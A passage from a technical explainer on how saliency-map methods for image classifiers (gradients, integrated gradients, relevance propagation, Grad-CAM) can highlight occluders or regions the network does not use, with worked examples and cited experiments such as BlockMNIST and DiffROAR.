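Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation of the classifier and uses similar training images to find which inputs vary with its output. It beat the other explanation methods on most of their artificial images, though edge detectors matched or outperformed it when the shapes varied in position against correlated noise. It also assumes that images are aligned, as brain scans are. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for natural images, where the bird and the smoke can be anywhere.

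### Scores or probabilities

The gradients discussed so far are those of a class score, but the network's prediction depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ of the image to every class score changes every score gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because $g$ cancels when the network compares the scores. If $g$ were ten times the total yellowness of the image, the gradient maps for "rooster" and every other class would have large values on the petals, but the network would classify every photograph as before.

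*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a working classifier. Altering the classifier strongly distorted the heat maps computed from scores but left those computed from probabilities unchanged. The alteration was deliberate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a $g$. But the usual training objective depends only on the network's probabilities, so it doesn't directly prevent such a $g$ either.

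Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why score gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. They note that one can read a class score as a measure of how typical an image is of its class (formally, an unnormalised log-density). On that reading, the gradient points towards a more typical picture of a rooster, and flowers in front of the bird might get a large gradient because few rooster pictures contain them. This resembles the restoration argument, but it would apply to an unusual object anywhere in the frame.

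They tested the general idea by training networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Training the scores to fit the distribution of real images better made the gradients better at identifying pixels that the network could do without, and making the fit worse had the opposite effect. The better fit lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. Their ordinary network rated noisy images as more typical than real ones, so in standard networks the gradient at best points roughly towards typical roosters.

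Using probabilities avoids the problem of the shared function, but it brings the other classes into the map. For the probability $p_r$ of "rooster" and class scores $S_j$, the gradient is

$$\nabla p_r = p_r\Big(\nabla S_r - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j\Big)$$

It compares the rooster's score gradient with the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. This matters most when the occluder resembles a rival class. Suppose the flowers are daisies, the network also has a class "daisy", and it gives "rooster" 60% and "daisy" 40%. The formula then reduces to $p_r\,p_d\,(\nabla S_r - \nabla S_d)$, with $p_r\,p_d = 0.24$. The gradients in this table are invented:

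| Pixel | Gradient of rooster score | Gradient of daisy score | Gradient of rooster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 2 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Daisy petal | 0 | 4 | −0.96 |
| Pixel that raises both scores equally | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The petal is dark in the map of the rooster score. In the map of the rooster probability, it is twice as bright as the comb, because stronger evidence for "daisy" would lower the rooster probability. The hidden feathers do not cause this brightness. The gradient's sign would show that the petal counts against "rooster", but most gradient maps discard the sign. The last row shows the opposite disagreement. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes such a case, in which the probability gradient is zero while the score gradient can have any size.

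The same formula may explain part of the result with the two dogs. Rosenzweig and colleagues say they take the gradient of a class's probability. When "English springer" has a probability of 99.98%, the gradient of the "Border collie" probability is nearly proportional to the gradient of the collie score minus the gradient of the springer score. Pixels that matter for the springer will then be bright on both maps, even if the network distinguishes the dogs easily.

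Neither the class score nor the probability is a safe choice in general. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores so that rival classes would not interfere, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained scores. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against score gradients, but they also show that the gradient of the training loss, which depends only on the probabilities, can be manipulated. Adding a ripple with a height of 0.001 to the loss barely changes its value, but a narrow enough ripple can change the gradient by any amount. The loss gradient is also close to zero when the network is very confident, so noise can dominate it.

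If the occluder looks like a known rival class, a third option is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $S_r - S_d$. Any function added to both scores cancels, and the gradient doesn't shrink towards zero just because the network is confident. It will mark the daisies, but it shows only which small changes would favour "rooster" over "daisy".

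## Do methods that explain the output value keep clear of the occluder?

Methods that explain the output value can still highlight the occluder. In the four-patch example, the covered body contributed nothing because its input measured the presence of a feature and was zero. Suppose the input for that patch is instead the brightness of the petals, 0.9, and its weight is still 3. Gradient times input then gives the patch 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, more than the comb's 2.

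It might seem that the petals deserve this, since they raise the score from 2.5 to 5.2. But a classifier can also have a constant term. If it subtracts 2.7 from every score, petals have no more effect than a feature presence of zero had, and the output is 2.5 again:

| Part of the score | Input as feature presence | Contribution | Input as brightness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comb | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
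| Wattle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Body, covered by flowers | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | | 0 | | −2.7 |
| Sum | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

Both sets of contributions add up to the score, but the constant belongs to no pixel, so a heat map can't show it. The viewer sees only bright petals.

Two methods can both satisfy conservation and still divide the same output differently among the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input. A method from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive assigns 0.5 to each. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

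### Shifting every input by a constant

The brightness example is a small case of a problem that *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* demonstrated on a trained network. The network classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The researchers then built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights $w$, and only the constants $b$ in its first layer differed, to cancel the shift $m$:

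$$b_2 = b_1 - w^T m$$

The two networks made identical predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and had identical gradient maps, but their maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline differed. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gave the same map for both networks, because black shifted from 0 to −1 with the rest of the image. When the researchers used a shift that varied across the image in a checkerboard pattern, the pattern appeared in that method's map too. They also calculated a shift that would make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient times input map, limiting it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps of all three methods.

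This result is less damning than it looks, because the cat appears only when the baseline is left unshifted. The second network expects shifted images, so a fair comparison should shift the baseline as well. The difference between image and baseline is then the same for both networks, and so is the integrated gradients map. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this among the method's formal properties as affine scale invariance.

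With gradient times input, however, the baseline is easy to overlook. It is an unstated zero, and its colour depends on how the images were prepared. For many image networks, the software first subtracts the average colour of the training photographs from the pixel values. Zero is then a dull grey, so a grey stone in front of the rooster would get almost no contribution, while white petals could get a large one.

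### Integrated gradients and the colour of the occluder

Integrated gradients makes the baseline $x'$ explicit. The contribution of input $i$ is

$$C_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from the baseline, and the integral averages the gradient along the way. This solves the problem of saturated units, because a fully visible comb whose gradient is zero still gets credit for the positive gradient it had while fading in. In practice, the software adds up gradients at 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the contributions sum to approximately the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

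The factor in front of the integral has an awkward consequence for occluders. If the baseline is black and the occluder is black too, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so the occluder scores exactly zero whatever the network does. Even a network that had learned to recognise roosters by the black fence in front of them would produce a map with an unmarked fence. A white occluder is as far from the baseline as a pixel can be, and it gets a contribution unless its average gradient is zero. For a patch with a weight of 3 in a linear classifier, the contributions are:

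| Occluder | Black baseline (0) | Grey baseline (0.5) | White baseline (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Grey (0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| White (1) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Because the classifier is the same in all nine cells, a dark patch on the map may mean only that the occluder is the same colour as the baseline.

The flowers hide the same part of the rooster in darkened copies of the photograph as in the original. If a body detector is active in a darkened copy, the petals have a gradient for the same reasons as in the original. Integrated gradients then multiplies the petals' average gradient by their brightness.

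Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because a black image contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, point out what this does to a killer whale, whose black parts go unmarked. They accept that a method should not highlight missing features. The trouble is that black pixels can also be part of the object. Their comparison of other baselines bears on occluders too:

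- A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail. A plain petal looks much the same after blurring, so its interior gets little contribution and its edges get more.
- Random noise exempts no particular colour, but some pixels will match the noise by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this.
- *Expected gradients* averages over baselines drawn from the training photographs. For a linear classifier this gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value at that position. If the average brightness is 0.5, the petals with brightness 0.9 get 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

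None of these baselines shows the same scene without the flowers. Sturmfels and colleagues tested them on 1,000 images by replacing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell. Noise and training photographs mostly did best, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also a blur. The researchers did not pick a best baseline. *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) reports that the expected gradients method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

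### Changing the path

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, change the path from the baseline to the image so that broad structures appear before fine ones. An intermediate image can then be grey where both the baseline and the final image are black, so a black occluder no longer has to score zero. Kim and colleagues caution that the mathematical argument for their path doesn't make the resulting map faithful, and that the same is true of the straight path.

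Another problem with the straight path, according to Murphy and Shrestha (2026) in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, is that much of the total attribution accumulates early, while the picture still looks more like the baseline than the photograph. In a two-dimensional test, they moved a bump in the function's output around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining. The attributions from integrated gradients changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point.

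Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each intermediate image with a cloud of noisy images. At the start every pixel is almost pure noise around the average colour. The noise then shrinks while its centre moves towards the pixel's real value, and the method divides up the change in the network's average output. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of the results for the network ResNet-50:

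| Method | Effect of restoring and removing the pixels with positive contributions | Agreement between contributions and changes in the output | Share of positive contributions on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.004 | −0.004 | 49% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.076 | 0.020 | 52% |
| Expected gradients | 0.086 | 0.014 | 50% |
| Blur-IG, which starts from a blurred image | 0.085 | 0.003 | 57% |
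| Reveal-IG | 0.234 | 0.080 | 60% |

Reveal-IG was clearly the best on the first two measures, although one method in the full comparison put more of its positive contributions on the object (61%). It was also best or second-best on every measure for a vision transformer. But two fifths of its positive contributions still fell outside the object. The agreement in the third column is the correlation between the summed contributions of random groups of pixels and the change in the score when those pixels are removed. A perfect method would get 1. Reveal-IG got 0.08, so its contributions hardly predict how removing a group of pixels changes the score, even though they add up correctly over the whole image.

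The method takes about 1.1 seconds per image, seven times as long as integrated gradients. Some noise remains at the end of the path, so the contributions sum to a change in the average output for slightly noisy images, not exactly to the photograph's score. It exempts no colour in advance, so black occluders get no special treatment, but the flowers still emerge from the noise together with the visible parts of the bird.

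### Relevance propagation on one small layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation does not require choosing a baseline image, but its result depends on the rule for dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it.

Take a single output unit with three inputs. Input $j$ has activation $a_j$ and weight $w_j$, so it adds $z_j = a_j w_j$ to the unit's total. If the unit has to distribute an amount $R$ and its total is positive, the *epsilon rule* gives input $j$

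$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i + \varepsilon}\,R$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The *alpha-beta rule* separates the positive terms $z^+$ from the negative terms $z^-$:

$$R_j = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_j^+}{\sum_i z_i^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_j^-}{\sum_i z_i^-}\right)R, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

(*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) writes a plus sign before β, so its β has the opposite sign.)

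Suppose the comb adds 4 to the rooster score, some grass subtracts 1, and the flowers add 1, subtract 1 or do nothing. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the rules give the following contributions, each time in the order comb, grass, flowers:

| Effect of the flowers | Terms $z_j$ | Output | Epsilon rule | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excite | 4, −1, 1 | 4 | 4, −1, 1 | 3.2, 0, 0.8 | 6.4, −4, 1.6 |
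| Inhibit | 4, −1, −1 | 2 | 4, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, −1, −1 |
| None | 4, −1, 0 | 3 | 4, −1, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 6, −3, 0 |

Every set of scores adds up to the output. The epsilon rule gives the flowers a score equal to their term. With α = 1 and β = 0, flowers that count against "rooster" get the same score as flowers that don't matter. With α = 2 and β = 1, evidence against the class appears in the map, but its size can be misleading. For example, the grass subtracts 1 from the output in every row, but its score is −4, −1 or −3.

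A larger $\varepsilon$ makes some of the score disappear. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the flowers in the first row get 0.8 instead of 1, and the three contributions add up to 3.2 instead of 4. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), $\varepsilon$ and the network's constants both absorb part of the score that the rule distributes, so conservation is only approximate in practice.

With one more layer, the flowers can be marked even when they have no effect on the output. Suppose unit A receives 4 from the comb and 1 from the flowers, unit B receives 1 from the flowers, and the output is A − B = 4. A stronger signal from the flowers raises both units equally, so the output doesn't change. The epsilon rule sends 5 to A and −1 to B, and the flowers' shares of 1 and −1 cancel. With α = 1 and β = 0, the whole output goes to A because B has a negative weight, and the flowers receive a fifth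 of it, 0.8.

However, the epsilon rule has the same weakness as gradient times input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the two coincide in ordinary networks of rectified linear units when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Bright petals can therefore get a large contribution just because they are bright. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends α = 1 and β = 0 for the hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that rule credits a pixel for being bright when its weight is positive ($x_i w_i$) and for being dark when its weight is negative ($(1 - x_i)|w_i|$). A black occluder can then receive a contribution, whereas integrated gradients with a black baseline never gives it one.

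### Do the rules take account of the class?

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious fault in the setting α = 1, β = 0. It passes on only positive shares, so information about the class fades on the way down. Suppose each unit gives two thirds of what it receives to the unit directly below it and one third to that unit's neighbour. If the whole score starts at the left unit, the split is 67% to 33% after one layer and 50.2% to 49.8% after five. Starting at the right unit would give almost the same result after five layers, so the map barely depends on where the score came from, even though the total is preserved.

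They proved that long chains of such steps converge in this way under fairly general conditions, and measured the effect on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet photographs. The affected rules produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked the same. The more balanced setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon$ at zero did not, and neither did DeepLIFT, a related method that lets positive and negative shares mix.

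In the rooster image, the maps for "rooster" and "daisy" could be almost identical. If so, highlighting on the flowers would show that the lower layers respond to petals, as they would in any photograph of flowers.

Practitioners often combine the rules, using the epsilon rule near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues also tested this combination. On VGG-16, changes to the later layers did affect the maps, but mostly by making whole areas brighter or dimmer, and on ResNet-50 the problem remained. Subtracting the map of the other classes shows a difference between classes but does not remove the convergence.

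Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several inventors of relevance propagation, replied to this kind of criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argue that if the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can make it important, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure whatever the later layers do. They also blurred the marked regions and measured the fall in the prediction, and report that several versions of relevance propagation did better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

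The first argument is sound for a smooth lake or a clear sky. It doesn't help much with flowers, because petals have edges and colours that early layers respond to strongly, and only later layers can distinguish them from feathers. The blurring results do show that the maps find pixels the network needs. But guided backpropagation also did well in that test, and its maps barely depend on the last layers either, so doing well on it doesn't show that a map is specific to "rooster".

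Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation for a different reason. They built two small networks that compute the same function, and relevance propagation gave them different contributions for the same input. Whether the method marks the flowers could therefore depend on how a network computes its output, even when another network gives the same output for every photograph. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it uses only the function's gradients.

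### Relevance propagation in transformers

The rules above suit convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. *Attention weights*, computed anew for each image, determine how much each patch passes on. The transformer also rescales its activations by a factor that depends on their spread. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that both operations break conservation, and proposed treating the attention weights and the scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. With these held constant, the method reduces to gradient times input, which is easy to program.

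*HiLRP* (2026) applies the same idea to vision transformers. Its program records the sum of the contributions at each stage and stops if it finds an unadjusted normalisation layer. For linear and convolutional layers, it uses a rule related to the alpha-beta rule that favours positive terms. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that such rules have worked better for images, while the epsilon rule has worked better for text.

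Freezing the attention weights can hide the influence of an occluder. Suppose an attention layer gives a weight of 0.75 to the comb's patch, which has a value of 4, and 0.25 to a patch of flowers, which has a value of 0. The output is 3, and with the weights frozen, all of it is assigned to the comb. But the weights always add up to 1, so without the flowers the comb would have a weight of 1 and the output would be 4. The flowers lower the score by drawing attention away from the comb, but the map shows nothing there. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that AttnLRP, a method from 2024, divides the contribution between the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP then traces the weights' share back through their calculation, so the flowers can receive a share for their effect on attention.

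## What happens in networks whose informative region is known in advance?

In an ordinary photograph, it is hard to check whether a network uses the pixels that a saliency map marks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli avoided this problem in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) by building images in which only one region contains information about the class.

Each image in their data set, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and this digit determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with two diagonals, regardless of the class. The order of the blocks is random.

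Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and the convolutional network ResNet-18 on these images. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. But their gradient maps marked both blocks. The same happened when the digits were 2 and 4, 3 and 7, or all ten. The gradient marked the digit alone only after *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause mistakes.

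### Feature leakage

According to Shah and colleagues, the null block is bright because other images have a digit there. The network has to react to digit strokes at both the top and the bottom, and its gradient shows both sensitivities even when only one position contains a digit. They call this *feature leakage*.

BlockMNIST-Top, a second data set built to test the explanation, always has the digit at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it marked the digit and left the null block dark. An image with its digit at the top could belong to either data set, so the null block's brightness in the gradient map depends on the other training images. The networks also relied on the digit's position. When the digit was at the bottom, their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

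Shah and colleagues also considered whether the marks were left over from the network's random initial weights. They found this unlikely, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

Leakage also occurred with methods other than the plain gradient. In example maps from ordinary networks, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and masking with small squares marked the null block as well as the digit. For ResNet-18, relevance propagation sometimes marked *only* the null block, and it still marked that block on BlockMNIST-Top and after adversarial training. The masking result is surprising because blanking the whole null block hardly ever changed a prediction, but a masking map can also record output changes too small to alter the predicted class.

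### A theorem for simplified images

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the problem. An image now has $d$ blocks, and one block in the first half contains the signal:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \ldots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d]$$

Here $y$ is the class, +1 or −1, and $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1. The position $j$ is random within the first half of the blocks, so the second half never contains a signal. The $g_i$ are random vectors of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the amount of noise.

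The theorem assumes that $\eta$ is below $1/(10d)$ and that the network has one hidden layer of infinitely many rectified linear units. It concerns the *max-margin classifier*, which maximizes the score of the least clear-cut training image for a given size of weights. Chizat and Bach had shown earlier that training, if it converges, leads to such a classifier. The theorem states that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every image, has the same non-zero size in all blocks of the first half and is zero in the second half. This classifier's gradient therefore shows where a signal *can* occur, but not where it occurs in a given image.

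The proof constructs the classifier explicitly. It first adds up how well each block in the first half matches the pattern, and then passes the sum $a$ through two units with the same constant $b$:

$$a(x) = \sum_{i \le d/2} \langle u^*, x_i \rangle, \qquad f(x) \propto \max(0,\, b + a) - \max(0,\, b - a)$$

Every block in the first half enters the sum with the same weight, so its gradient is the same whether or not it contains the signal.

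The rest of the proof shows that no other classifier has a larger margin. A unit that responds to all the places helps with every image, while a unit that responds to one place helps only with images that have their signal there. If a unit has unequal weights for two places, replacing both with their average shortens the weight vector without lowering the unit's average score. The weights can then be scaled up to the limit, which increases the margin. With five possible places and no noise, the two averaging units have a margin of 0.204, compared with 0.071 for ten units, two for each place, under the same limit on the weights.

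Shah and colleagues also trained a real network with 10,000 hidden units on images made up of ten numbers each, in which the signal could be in any of the first five. The network's gradient was equally large for all five, although such a network can single out the one containing the signal.

The theorem shows that a leaking max-margin classifier exists, but not that every trained network is one. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides support by analysing the training process. It proves that, for images that fall into clusters, each with its own feature, each unit's weights come close to an average of all the features of its class after a finite number of training steps. The network it studies also has only one hidden layer, and the proof requires far more input values than clusters.

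When Li and colleagues gave each cluster its own label, the units learned separate features. This suggests that treating "0 at the top" and "0 at the bottom" as different classes in BlockMNIST might reduce leakage. But their experiments measured weight alignment and resistance to adversarial changes, not saliency maps.

### Why adversarial training changes the map

The example with five possible places suggests why adversarial training helps. Suppose the value is 1 at the place with the signal and 0 at the other four. The averaging classifier depends on the sum, which is 1. If an adversary can lower every value by 0.35, the sum becomes 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, and the classifier gets the class wrong. A unit that responds to a single place, and only to values above 0.5, would still respond to the lowered signal of 0.65 but not to changes of 0.35 elsewhere.

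In the unaltered image, the units for the four empty places are inactive, so they block the gradient there. Shah and colleagues prove that the gradient of their version of this classifier marks only the place with the signal. They conjecture that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this general kind. When they trained their 10,000-unit network against changes of up to 0.35, its gradient singled out the right place.

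A more general theory comes from Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. If an adversary can change each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the most it can lower the score is approximately

$$\varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, which tends to push many entries to zero. Lunk and colleagues proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit as the amount of data and the number of units grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They showed that a close relative of adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that best balances small gradients against low complexity. A map with few bright pixels can still highlight the wrong ones, but sensitivity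 to an empty region is a likely candidate for removal because it reduces robustness and the network may not need it to classify the image.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) argue instead that robust training mostly removes sensitivity to changes that make an image unlike any natural one. They also argue that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies only on the informative part of the image. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. Noise on the letter affected an ordinary ResNet-18 less than noise on the digit did, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

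This account has two limits that matter for photographs. It requires a part of the image that is independent of the class, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that with many varied classes even the background can be informative. They also found that beyond a moderate level of robust training, accuracy fell and the gradients became less similar to those of a model of natural images. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable when noise was added to the image, but could make them less stable relative to the network's output.

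### DiffROAR: comparing the top and bottom pixels

Real photographs have no null block. For these, Shah and colleagues devised a test called DiffROAR, which measures whether pixels with large gradients contain more information about the class than pixels with small ones:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score.
2. Make two masked copies of the training and test images. One keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent, with zeros everywhere else.
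3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on the test images with the same masking.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means that the ranking puts informative pixels first. A random ranking would give zero on average, and a negative result means that the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each value of $k$, with these results:

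| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive at every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | About the same as a random ranking at most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
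| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

Ordinary gradients thus passed on SVHN. They also passed narrowly in two of three further convolutional networks. When a fifth of the pixels were kept, the differences were about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception-v3 and 1 for VGG-11, compared with roughly 15 after adversarial training. The ordinary networks still failed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 when the gradient of the training loss was used instead of that of the class score. But taking the gradient's sign into account improved the results of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when less than half of the pixels remained.

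Leakage of the kind in Shah and colleagues' theorem would not produce negative DiffROAR scores, although they suggest that leakage may explain the failures. In the images of ten numbers, the gradient is equally large in the five places where the signal can occur and zero in the other five. A new network could reach 100% accuracy if trained on the top half, which always contains the signal, but only 50%, by guessing, if trained on the bottom half. DiffROAR would therefore be +50 points despite complete leakage. This means a network can pass the test even if its gradient map marks empty places, and the negative scores on photographs need some additional explanation.

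The test also assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the test's main limitation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that information left in the masked images can distort retraining tests.

### Later measurements of leakage

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, repeated the BlockMNIST experiment with integrated gradients. They measured leakage by the overall size of the contributions in the null block, which would ideally be zero:

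| Training | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, one-step changes (FGSM) | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, changes refined over several steps (PGD) | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| Yang and colleagues' own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% |

Stronger adversarial training lowered leakage by 37%, while the weaker form lowered it by only 9%. The gradient penalty made the network much more resistant to adversarial changes but barely reduced leakage, and Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness alone is not enough. However, their measure doesn't compare the null block with the digit, so a network whose contributions were smaller everywhere would get a better result even if its map looked the same.

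*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) used the same measure and found 3.597 for an ordinary network. Editing the network's weights using a single cleaned image reduced this to 2.417 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 99.03%.

Both papers describe leakage as a network relying on an irrelevant pattern, but the blanking test in the original experiment is evidence against that interpretation.

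These experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks, and nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for vision transformers. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) studies "leakage" in classifiers that include vision transformers, but it uses the word for a different problem, in which information reaches a region from the rest of the image inside the network. ProtoViT, a classifier built on a vision transformer, was only 0.2% to 10.6% accurate on eight data sets when each region that an explanation pointed to had to be processed in isolation. This leaves open whether a transformer's gradient would mark an empty place because other images have a digit there.

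### From the null block to an occluder

Like the flowers, the null block is where evidence for the class could have been, although it doesn't hide anything. BlockMNIST therefore confirms an important part of the rooster argument in trained networks, namely that a gradient can be large on a pattern that the network doesn't need for its prediction. Shah and colleagues say that the gradient includes "counterfactual changes" in the null block. They find this intuitive in hindsight, but misleading for anyone who wants to know which region supported the prediction.

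The cause is somewhat different, however. The rooster argument depends on what is missing from this photograph, whereas the digit in a BlockMNIST image is complete. Leakage depends on where the class's features appeared in *other* images. If leakage were the only cause, flowers with nothing behind them could be as bright in the saliency map as flowers that hide a wing, provided roosters had often appeared in that part of the frame.

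Roosters can also appear almost anywhere and at any size, while the digit can appear in only two places. Leakage in photographs might therefore spread over the whole image without concentrating on the occluder. Something else, such as a detector activated by the visible half of a wing, would have to help make the petals stand out from their surroundings.

For the same reason, the success of adversarial training on BlockMNIST may not carry over to partly occluded objects. A robust network can ignore the null block in BlockMNIST because the whole digit is visible elsewhere. When half of the bird is hidden, the network may need a detector that extends across the petals to recognise the visible half.

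A modified BlockMNIST could separate these causes. An experimenter could place the square over half of a digit and compare the gradient there with the gradient on an identical square in an empty place where digits sometimes occur. If the square over the digit were consistently brighter in the saliency map, leakage alone could not explain the difference.

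## Can class activation maps mark regions the network does not use?

Class activation maps can mark regions the network does not use, but for a different reason than the plain gradient. A class activation map shows where in an image the network detected features that matter for a class. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, uses the gradient to determine which features matter but discards information about where they matter. An occluder can therefore appear bright because it contains a feature that the network uses only in other parts of the image.

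### How Grad-CAM works

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of *feature maps*. Each one is a grid of cells that records how strongly one learned feature is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the features correspond to things like parts of objects. In VGG-16, each feature map there has 14 by 14 cells. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ in cell $(i,j)$ and $S$ for the class score. The method has six steps:

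1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps.
2. Work backwards from the class score to the feature maps, which gives a gradient for every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradient over all $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map, $\alpha_k$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.

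Steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

*Grad-CAM* explains step 5 by saying that negative values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

The gradient enters in step 2 and loses its location in step 3. After that, only the feature maps carry location, and they are the same for every class. This helps when something hides part of the object. If the flowers don't activate a feather feature, that feature adds nothing to the map over the flowers, even if real feathers there would raise the score a lot. Grad-CAM therefore largely avoids the original rooster problem, but it relies on each feature's average weight being right for every cell.

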